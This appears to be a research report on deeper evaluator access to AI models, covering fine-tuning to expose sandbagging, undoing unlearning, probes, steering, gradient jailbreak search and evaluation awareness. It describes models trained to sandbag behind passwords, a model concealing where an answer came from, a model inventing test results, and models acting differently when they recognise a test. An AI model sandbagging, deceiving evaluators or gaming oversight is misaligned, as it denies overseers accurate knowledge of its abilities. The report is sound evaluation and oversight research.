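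Fine-tuning can also expose sandbagging, in which a model has learned to hide an ability during tests. When an evaluator trains the model on correct answers, the loss stays high as long as the model hides the ability. Weakening the tendency to hide it is usually the fastest way to lower the loss, so the model's score can jump after very little training.

### Supervised training, reinforcement learning and custom losses

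The simplest interface offers supervised fine-tuning, in which the evaluator supplies prompts paired with the answers the model should give. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the loss is 0.69 + 4.61 = 5.30. Raising the second probability to 0.5 reduces the loss to 1.39. Companies already sell this service for some models, and Charnock and colleagues cite GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform as an example.

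Supervised training needs correct answers for the model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator supplies tasks and a way of scoring attempts, and the model trains on its own attempts. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The success gets a value of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the successful approach more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. If the model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has only a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a success.

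A custom loss function lets the evaluator choose what training minimises. For example, the loss could push the model towards a dangerous answer while penalising any change in its replies to ordinary questions. It could also depend on the model's activations.

A developer can offer supervised training, reinforcement learning and custom losses without releasing the weights, but they require different amounts of trust. For supervised training, the developer receives a data file and lets the evaluator query the resulting model. Reinforcement learning takes more computing power, and someone has to run the evaluator's scoring procedure during training. A custom loss may require the developer to run an outsider's code next to the model's internals, and poorly confined code could copy out what it reads. This arrangement fits the category of de facto white-box access, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box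 GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also uses. Even the simplest of these interfaces is a limited form of base-weight access.

### Recovering knowledge that developers tried to erase

Che and colleagues tested how much suppressed knowledge an evaluator can recover by tampering with a model. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for 65 in total. They measured the remaining knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

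They then ran 11 attacks on every model. Five changed only the prompt. Of the six tampering attacks, two altered the model's internal values during a run, one removed some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The table gives scores for the original model and for the best version from four of the unlearning methods.

| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
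| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would probably have concluded that Representation Rerouting worked, since the best prompt attack raised the score by only 2 points. Tampering raised it by 40 points. Tamper Attack Resistance held up much better, but it left the model barely fluent and cut its score on a conversation test from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2.

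Very little training undid the unlearning. With at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples, Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 points from every method that had left the model usable. A single update recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

They also tested whether evaluators could use fine-tuning to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. For each model, they compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five prompt attacks, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. Team members from the UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that they had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

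So a score after fine-tuning is usually a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, though it can still be too low. All 65 models were made from the same small model, so the 64 successes are much weaker evidence than 64 successes on unrelated models would be. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models with different refusal training and again found fine-tuning tended to do better than prompts, but those were versions of the same Llama model too.

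### Training a model that hides its ability

The UK AI Security Institute tested sandbagging detection in a game it ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models and a blue team tried to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

Two of the five, named Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The red team had trained both from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate a much smaller model unless the input contained a hidden signal that acted as a password. The red team could use the password to show that the models still had their full abilities. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Two of the three honest models had odd habits meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages partway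 through an answer. The third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look large.

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the models' activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

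In phase two, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It took a single correct answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus, trained a model on it repeatedly and ran the test again. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. The team also cleared one of the honest models.

The blue team still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because it ran out of time. It never trained Oak on the hacking challenges, and it lowered its estimate for Oak from 93 to 49 per cent, which turned a correct answer into a wrong one. After the game, the researchers did that training and found that one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

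| Method | Sandbagging models | Honest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Try different prompts | Raised Cedar's scores less than those of some honest models | Some gains as large as the sandbaggers' |
| Train on one correct answer from the same test | Recovered full performance from both | Gains of about 10 points on some tests, more on tic-tac-toe |
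| Train on a correct answer from a different test | Worked on Cedar, had almost no effect on Oak | Gains of up to 10 points in a trusted comparison model |
| Train the model not to refuse | No improvement | No improvement |

The failure of anti-refusal training suggests that a helpful-only model cannot replace fine-tuning access. A model can still give wrong answers on purpose after its developer has removed every explicit refusal. Earlier studies had recovered hidden performance by fine-tuning, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training examples much more similar to the tests.

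Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. To detect it, an evaluator has to distinguish a model that was hiding its ability from one that learned something from the example, but measuring the ability only requires the model to perform as well as it can, whatever held it back before. They recommend that developers train models on correct answers before capability tests, even without evidence of sandbagging.

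This may work less well on a model that sandbags without having been trained to. The red team trained its models to underperform automatically, and further training may undo that more easily. A model that detects it is in training could perform well there and keep underperforming elsewhere. The method also needs correct answers. The blue team could get them from a stronger model, but an evaluator testing the strongest model available may need people to write them, and open-ended research questions may have no agreed correct answer.

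Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, but it depends on the model's own attempts. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good solutions on biosecurity and AI research tasks while behaving normally on related ones. Reinforcement learning then failed to restore their performance because the models produced too few successes to reinforce, as the GRPO arithmetic suggests. Supervised training on examples of good work quickly restored it. An evaluator with only a reinforcement learning interface could therefore miss an ability that a cheaper supervised run would reveal.

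### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Refusal tests are a poor measure of such a model's risks, because users can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with the model. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. It trained one version to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, mainly through reinforcement learning.

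Training raised the biology scores substantially. On long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20 per cent. The trained version still scored below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI also compared it with o3, an earlier closed model that the company had rated below the "High" threshold in its safety framework. The trained version scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three.

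In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version completed the simulated network attacks without hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble with tools. OpenAI also tried supervised training, which had worked well on sandbagging models, but it raised scores by no more than four points.

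Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the model no longer refusing and having learned to use a web browser better. They could say this because they reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing. Without those results, readers might have mistaken the whole gain for new biological skill.

The estimate could still be too low. OpenAI's specialised training sets were small and its tools were fairly simple. It also didn't give rival open-weight models the same training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the adversarially trained versions did not reach "High" in either area. OpenAI did not share those versions outside the company.

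No outside evaluator repeated the experiment. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise, and that outsiders would contribute more by reviewing the method. METR was one of the reviewers (METR, 2025). OpenAI first gave it a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model that had gone through similar training. Recommendations had to concern elicitation or further tests, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days.

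METR made 17 recommendations, including that OpenAI report how often the model refused before and after training. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as implemented and considered another, a request for clear criteria for rating a model "High", only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain the reasoning behind them. A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review METR's account, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

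The review seems to have improved the experiment. METR could judge whether the method was reasonable and whether OpenAI had left out obvious tests. It could not confirm the results by running the training itself, and without the thresholds it could not check whether the scores justified the final rating. In March, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared set of attacks and measurements that could make such tests easier to compare.

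### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

A higher score after training doesn't show whether the model already had the ability or gained it from the training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a model more reliable at things it could already produce, and creation as training it to do things that were previously out of its reach. Under these definitions, supervised training and reinforcement learning can each elicit or create abilities, although people often assume that supervised training elicits and reinforcement learning creates.

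In the auditing game, training on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe clearly taught most of the models, including honest ones, to score nearly 100 per cent. Their opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves in the example.

Cedar's results on other tests are hard to explain as skills learned from the training data. After training on one answer to a science question, it scored 17 points higher on the hacking challenges. One science answer can't contain the solutions to dozens of hacking problems, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal basis for distinguishing between surfacing a latent ability and imparting a new one. In practice, evaluators can apply a rough version of this reasoning, in which the case for a hidden ability is stronger when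 there is less training data and it is less related to the test.

Small gains are much harder to interpret. The blue team's trusted comparison model had no hidden ability, yet training on one example raised its score on some reasoning tasks by 10 points. The example may have taught it a better answer format or to work step by step. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which favours lucky results.

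A large gain from training can overstate how much a model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from training on a hacking example but only 13 from the password, so training added roughly 22 points beyond what the password unlocked. An evaluator without the password would have been right to suspect Oak, but might have thought it was hiding nearly three times as much as it was.

A good control is to give the same training to a similar model that lacks the ability. Some evidence suggests this comparison would be informative. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that some models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, whereas Che and colleagues reversed unlearning in 16 steps or fewer. Fast recovery therefore suggests that the model already had the knowledge, and slow improvement suggests that the fine-tuning taught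 it, though nobody has established a threshold between the two.

The pretrained base model can show what post-training hid, and it also helps the evaluator interpret fine-tuning results. If neither the base model nor the finished model shows an ability without extensive fine-tuning, the evaluator has more reason to think that the fine-tuning created the ability.

### Does this matter for a closed model?

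If the developer plans to publish the weights, it matters little whether fine-tuning revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one. An attacker can repeat the evaluator's training, so what matters is how much it costs and how much expertise it takes. The same is largely true if customers can fine-tune the model through an interface, except that the developer can screen their training data. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for evaluating both kinds of model.

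The case for fine-tuning access is weaker for a closed model that users can't fine-tune. Che and colleagues' tampering attacks succeeded 66 per cent of the time against Representation Rerouting, while their best prompt attack succeeded 28 per cent of the time. A developer could fairly object to a safety rating based on the higher figure. If the evaluator taught the model the dangerous skill, the result is even weaker evidence of what users can do.

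A hidden ability still matters, because a later jailbreak may reach it. Results from the UK institute's private attack suggest that fine-tuning accounts for that possibility fairly well, though imperfectly. Sandbagging matters even if no one can fine-tune the model, since a model that holds back during tests may not hold back when users or the developer's staff use it. Fine-tuning is also relevant if someone might steal the weights. For a closed model, it makes sense to report the fine-tuned score alongside the best result from prompting, and to treat a large gap as a reason for more testing.

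### Developers' objections and possible safeguards

Fine-tuning for a dangerous-capability test can create a model more dangerous than the one the developer intends to release. Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluator learns which training examples and bypass methods work, which would help attackers if the information leaked or the evaluator misused it. Setting up secure access also takes staff time, often from people busy preparing the release.

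The developer can limit the first risk by keeping the fine-tuned model on its own servers, logging every query and deleting the model after the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to what each evaluator needs. If the training only removes refusals, the extra danger is probably small, since developers such as OpenAI already make helpful-only models for their own tests. The danger is greater when the evaluator adds new skills, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

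Filtering the training data is a less satisfactory answer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe reliably detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem, so a filter on a public interface will miss some attacks. It may also block data that an evaluator needs for a test. Charnock and colleagues therefore list "unfiltered" fine-tuning among the kinds of access developers could grant. Vetting a few evaluators is more practical than offering everyone fine-tuning and screening their data for bad intentions. If the evaluators are few compared with the employees who already have similar tools, they add relatively little to the developer's existing risk.

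Evaluators can also reduce the amount of hazardous material that could leak. The blue team recovered Cedar's performance with ordinary test questions, and most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous ones. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging can often start with harmless examples and use hazardous material only if the results are inconclusive.

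To limit the staff time required, Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person at the developer. The computing cost depends on the test. Training on a single example is cheap enough to offer routinely, but few evaluators could pay for a run on the scale OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. For larger runs, the evaluator could specify the training, have the developer's staff run it, and then query the resulting model. This would have let METR test the gpt-oss results itself without needing OpenAI's infrastructure, although it would still have had to trust OpenAI to run the training as agreed.

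## What access to weights and internal states adds

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model still judges it by its outputs. Access to internal states also lets the evaluator examine the computation that produced those outputs, which matters because a model can give the same answer for different reasons. For example, a model may decline to sabotage a project because it has no tendency to sabotage, or because it recognised the project as a test.

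Researchers use five main kinds of method, and none of them requires the evaluator to hold a copy of the weights.

| Method | What the evaluator supplies | What comes back | Least access that is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Labelled examples, then text to check | A score | Activations from a few layers |
| Steering | An internal direction and a strength | The model's altered replies | Permission to change activations during a run |
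| Gradient-guided search | A forbidden answer to aim for | Prompts that produce it | Computation on the weights |
| Learned features and activation-to-text tools | Text to examine | Active concepts, or a description in words | Activations from one layer, plus a tool trained on that model |
| Comparison with the base model | The same prompts for both models | Differences in replies or activations | Queries to both models, or activations from both |

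Researchers also disagree about which work on internal states is grey-box and which is white-box. Tlaie and Farrell count steering and learned features as grey-box methods when they involve only single layers, while Casper and colleagues put most work on activations under de facto white-box access.

### Probes

A probe works from a model's activations. At each layer, these form a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Call this list *h*. The evaluator collects these lists for texts with known labels, such as lies and honest answers, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

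score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for lies and near 0 for honest answers. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If *h* had only two entries, 2 and −1, with *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score would be about 0.82.

The best evidence for probes comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study from FAR.AI. They assembled 163,016 transcripts and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. Half of the full set contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the transcript. They then tested probes on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, so no test of outputs alone could have distinguished the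 lies from the honest denials. The best probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

A false-positive rate of 3 per cent is a bigger problem when lies are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, then 100,000 answers contain 100 lies. The probe would catch 94 of them and also flag about 3,000 honest answers, so only about 3 in every 100 flagged answers would be lies. A probe like this is useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but a flag alone is not enough to conclude that an answer is a lie.

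Hollinsworth and colleagues also used probes to monitor AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. In one set of scenarios, the best probe scored a harmful step above an innocent one 98.7 per cent of the time, compared with 97.7 per cent for the best text-reading monitor. The probes also cost far less to run. However, the text monitors didn't have access to the agents' chain of thought, so the comparison doesn't cover monitors that read it.

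The probe also relied on a question that the researchers added after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On longer episodes, general questions produced false positives, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. An evaluator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would have trouble choosing the question.

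In both experiments, somebody had trained or told the model to misbehave. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. Overall, its detector scored a lie above an honest answer 98 per cent of the time on the larger of two models. It detected instructed lies almost perfectly, but it barely distinguished honest answers from spontaneous lies, which are the ones a safety evaluator most needs to find.

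In the same study, the detector worked about equally well whether it read activations from the model under training or from the original model before that training. This should worry users of probes, because the detector may have been responding largely to features of the text, which a simpler monitor could read directly. The hidden-goal test is valuable because it rules out that explanation.

A probe learns what to detect from its training examples. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it can generalise beyond them only if the model has some consistent internal mechanism for deception. The paper's hard case is a hypothetical model that is just an enormous table of stored answers, in which two lies need not share any internal state. Real models are presumably somewhere between that and a model with a single "deception" signal. *One Probe Won't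 Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception, and the probe trained for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Role-play makes detection harder still, since a model playing a flat-earther makes false statements without deceiving anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on such characters and describes role-play failures and spurious correlations.

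Evaluators can also use probes to argue that a model lacks some piece of information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of even-handed replies. But it is hard to show that no classifier could do this. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in the hidden-goal setting where Hollinsworth and colleagues later succeeded with more data and a more complex probe, so the information had apparently been present when the earlier probes failed.

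To run a probe, an evaluator needs activations from selected layers and tokens. The developer could avoid sharing even these activations by running the evaluator's probe on its own machines and returning only the scores.

### Steering

A probe can show that a model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, but the evaluator has to change the activations to find out whether the difference affects behaviour.

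The evaluator usually starts with pairs of similar prompts, one with a concept and one without. They record the average activations for each group and subtract the average without the concept from the average with it to get a direction, *v*. During a later run, the evaluator replaces each activation *h* with *h* + α*v*. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. To remove a direction, the evaluator subtracts the part of *h* that points along it. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

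Steering can fail in two common ways: too large a change makes the model write nonsense, and the direction may represent more than the intended concept. Anthropic addressed both problems in the system card (a developer's published report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 by keeping the change small and also steering with a control direction unrelated to safety. It made that direction by contrasting a train arriving at a station with one leaving.

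Anthropic tested whether the model's awareness of being graded during training affected how it wrote code, a question that correlations alone could not have settled. When Anthropic weakened that awareness, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it had followed instructions. Its reward in training also fell. The code itself changed much less than the presentation. Anthropic then edited training prompts to look more like real use. The same habits became less common although measured awareness fell only modestly, so something besides awareness must also have been causing them.

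An evaluator can steer a model without seeing its activations. The "steerable endpoints" that Apollo Research asks for would let an outsider reduce a model's test awareness using a direction the developer had already found. This would reveal little about the model's internals. But the outsider would have to trust that the developer had found the right direction, and could check this only by looking for changes in behaviour.

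### Searching for failures with gradients

Suppose an evaluator wants to find the 20 tokens that, when added to a dangerous request, make the model most likely to comply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change just one of the 20, and running the model on each one would be only the first step of the search.

A gradient gives a rough estimate for all two million at once. Inside the network, an embedding, which is a list of numbers, represents each token. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to an embedding, where a low loss means that the forbidden answer is likely. The estimated effect of replacing one token with another is

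change in loss ≈ *g* · (*e*ₙₑᵥ − *e*ₒₗᵈ)

where the *e* terms are the embeddings of the new and old tokens. The evaluator ranks the swaps by this estimate, runs the model on the best few hundred, keeps the one that works best and repeats the process.

The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so the evaluator has to test the candidates. The search can also get stuck, so finding nothing shows only that this search failed. A successful search often produces gibberish that no ordinary user would type. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people writing prompts by hand would almost never find such failures. Keeping the weights secret also does not fully protect a closed model. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 reused the results of gradient searches on open models.

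An evaluator can also keep the prompt fixed and search for a small change to the model's activations that makes it give the forbidden answer. Activations vary continuously, so gradients work much better on them than on text. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators can be more confident in a model that withstands such attacks. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because there may be no prompt that would produce the same activations. A developer could object to such a result on the same grounds as to one from fine-tuning a closed model.

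Gradient search is the most demanding of these methods because it requires repeated computation on the full set of weights. But the evaluator needs only the prompts that the search finds, so the developer could run it on its own machines and return those prompts with the model's replies, without sharing the gradients.

### Learned features and descriptions in words

Probes and steering require the evaluator to choose a concept first. Other tools are meant to list what is active inside the model without the evaluator specifying what to look for.

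A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

The *d* terms are directions the autoencoder learned, and training pushes most of the *f* values to zero. Researchers label each entry, or feature, by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Anthropic used features to examine an episode in which Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, but ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer to its task. The model submitted the answer without saying where it came from and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. This motive was plain from its written reasoning, which described a range that was "tight but not implausibly tight", but the text alone left open whether the broad search was deliberate. The features suggest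 it was an accident, because no worrying ones were active when the model wrote the search. Features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared.

Activation-to-text tools describe a model's activations in sentences. Anthropic's version, a natural language autoencoder, uses one language model to write a description of an activation and another to try to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but these can still contain false details. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate and that its output is not a reliable readout of a model's thoughts.

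Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a good example of what the tool can add. An early version of the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one "wins decisively" in its test runs. The model could not run code, so a reader of the transcript could tell that the claim was false. According to the tool's descriptions, the model had never run the test and was inventing the result. This is evidence that the model was not simply confused, which helps an evaluator distinguish deception from error.

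Both tools can miss what they are meant to find. Anthropic tried to measure grader awareness in Mythos 5 with sparse autoencoders and failed. It suspected that the relevant features were missing from the dictionary or that its labelling method was inadequate. It found the awareness with the activation-to-text tool, then checked the result with probes. An evaluator who had only the sparse autoencoders might have reported no grader awareness.

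Using either tool requires activations from only one layer, but training it takes a very large number of activations from the same model. An outside evaluator would have to collect those activations, which developers are likely to resist, or use the developer's tool and trust that it works.

### Does a model behave well because it recognises the test?

Apollo Research gives evaluation awareness as its main reason for wanting deeper access. Its May 2026 argument relies heavily on two sets of results, which support it to different degrees. One set did not involve the model's internals.

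That experiment came from a project Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on o3, and the figures are Apollo Research's. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule.

| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove passages about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
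| Insert passages about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The model behaved worse when its reasoning didn't mention a test. The starting rates of bad behavior differ, presumably because the researchers could remove mentions of a test only from runs that had them and insert them only into runs that didn't. Removing them almost doubled the rate, bringing it close to the starting rate in the runs without them. Inserting them lowered the rate by only about half the difference between the two starting rates. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be. The results may still understate the effect, because a model can continue to treat a situation as a test after someone deletes the sentence saying so.

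To repeat the experiment, an evaluator would need to read the raw chain of thought, edit it and have the model continue from the edited version. Developers don't usually allow this much access, but it requires neither weights nor activations. The more likely obstacle is developers' defences against distillation. A developer could exempt an evaluator from these, or make the edits itself on the evaluator's instructions.

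The other set of results required internal access. In automated tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an activation-to-text tool to look for signs that the model regarded the situation as a test, and a separate AI grader to check whether the model said so. Apollo Research summarises the outcome as 6.5 per cent unspoken awareness and 0.8 per cent spoken. The text of Anthropic's system card gives only the combined total, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial online summary of the card, breaks down the card's chart into figures that add up to the same total.

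| What the tests found | Share of turns |
| --- | --- |
| No sign of awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous signs | 9.4% |
| Unspoken awareness only | 6.5% |
| Spoken awareness only | 0.8% |
| Both kinds of evidence | 0.3% |

So the model mentioned being tested in about 1.1 per cent of turns, and the 0.8 per cent covers only the turns where the tool found nothing. Unspoken awareness was about six times as common as spoken awareness, not the eight times implied by the shorter summary. The ambiguous turns outnumber all the clear cases combined, so the true rate could be much higher.

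Apollo Research credits the finding to probes as well as the activation-to-text tool, but the percentages come from the tool. Anthropic built a probe for test awareness but found it "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the tool's results.

As a check, Anthropic ran the tool on about 2,700 turns from real coding work by its own staff and found signs of test awareness in seven of them, or 0.3 per cent. The tool is therefore unlikely to flag awareness everywhere. But the tests were often dramatic, with themes such as shutdown and dangerous secrets, and Anthropic acknowledges that the tool might produce more false signs of awareness in real situations with such high stakes.

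Anthropic then weakened the relevant internal directions in an early version of the model. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with its test awareness reduced, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic also saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that produced the most unspoken test awareness and the others.

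Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume test awareness is always present and always materially affects black-box results. The evidence supports a large effect for o3. For Mythos Preview, the effect was fairly small and mostly concerned misuse rather than the deception and power-seeking that worry Apollo Research most. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and steering may have suppressed only part of the model's test awareness. Both are good reasons to let an outsider repeat the experiment.

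Estimates of how common test awareness is depend heavily on how researchers measure it. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness*, which shares its title with the online summary, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The 80 per cent figure is not comparable with Anthropic's figures because a model may be able to identify a test without thinking about it while working.

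Anthropic compared probes, its activation-to-text tool and follow-up questions to the model as ways of detecting whether Mythos 5 was aware of being tested. All three found high rates of awareness in Anthropic's automated tests, but they agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed it. Asking follow-up questions and making the tests more realistic don't require internal access. Scenarios built from real coding sessions produced the least awareness, though still more than actual use did.

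### What the base model is good for

The base model gives an evaluator a baseline from before safety training. For example, the evaluator can give the base model and the finished model 1,000 matched prompts and count how often each produces a given unwanted behaviour.

| Base model | Finished model | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 300 | Post-training caused or strengthened the behaviour |
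| 300 | 30 | Post-training suppressed it, and it might return |
| 300 | 300 | It came from pretraining, and post-training left it alone |

The explanation matters because it shows the developer what to fix. If a model learned to flatter users because flattery scored well in post-training, filtering the pretraining data won't help.

The comparison is less reliable than the table suggests. A base model continues the text it is given, so its rate of bad behaviour depends on whether the prompt resembles a careful manual or an argument on an internet forum. A count of 30 may mean that the behaviour is rare in the base model or that the evaluator framed the prompts badly. Trying several framings and giving both models identical raw text reduce this problem but don't remove it.

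Post-training also has many stages, and comparing the model before and after shows only their combined effect. Intermediate snapshots can narrow down when a behaviour appeared. The closest published evidence on a frontier model comes from Anthropic, which measured grader awareness across snapshots of a version of Mythos 5. Awareness rose during training on all three measures, mainly in the coding exercises where a model could gain most by satisfying an automated grader. This is reasonable evidence that training encouraged it, although Anthropic warns that the version it studied differed from the released model.

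An evaluator with internal access can run the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning, then subtract one set of activations from the other to see where the two versions process it differently. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent that compared activations this way identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. Casper and colleagues suggest that an auditor who has the weights from before and after an attempted fix can better judge whether it worked.

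It is uncertain how well this would work with a true base model. Narrow fine-tuning on one subject leaves a small, readable trace, but full post-training changes the model's style, refusals, tool use and much else at once, so a hidden problem would be a small part of a large difference. Neither the snapshot study nor the fine-tuning experiment gave auditors a frontier model's pretrained base and measured how much it helped. The case for base-model access rests mainly on the sound reasoning that auditors benefit from a baseline, and only a little on demonstrated results.

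Comparing the two models' replies requires only the ability to query them. Comparing their activations requires access to matching layers in both, and comparing their weights requires the ability to run computations on both sets. An evaluator who wants to know whether safety training suppressed a behaviour can learn a lot from queries alone and should probably start there.

### AuditBench

Most of the evidence above comes from cases where a tool found something. *AuditBench* tests how often tools help an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom were Anthropic staff or fellows, planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. These included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and making up citations on AI safety.

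The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess to it. One method used only good examples of keeping the secret, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining these options produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the researchers could repeat each audit many times. Auditing games with human players, such as an earlier one about a hidden objective, can't be rerun once the players know the answer. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation by listing 10 guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

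| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

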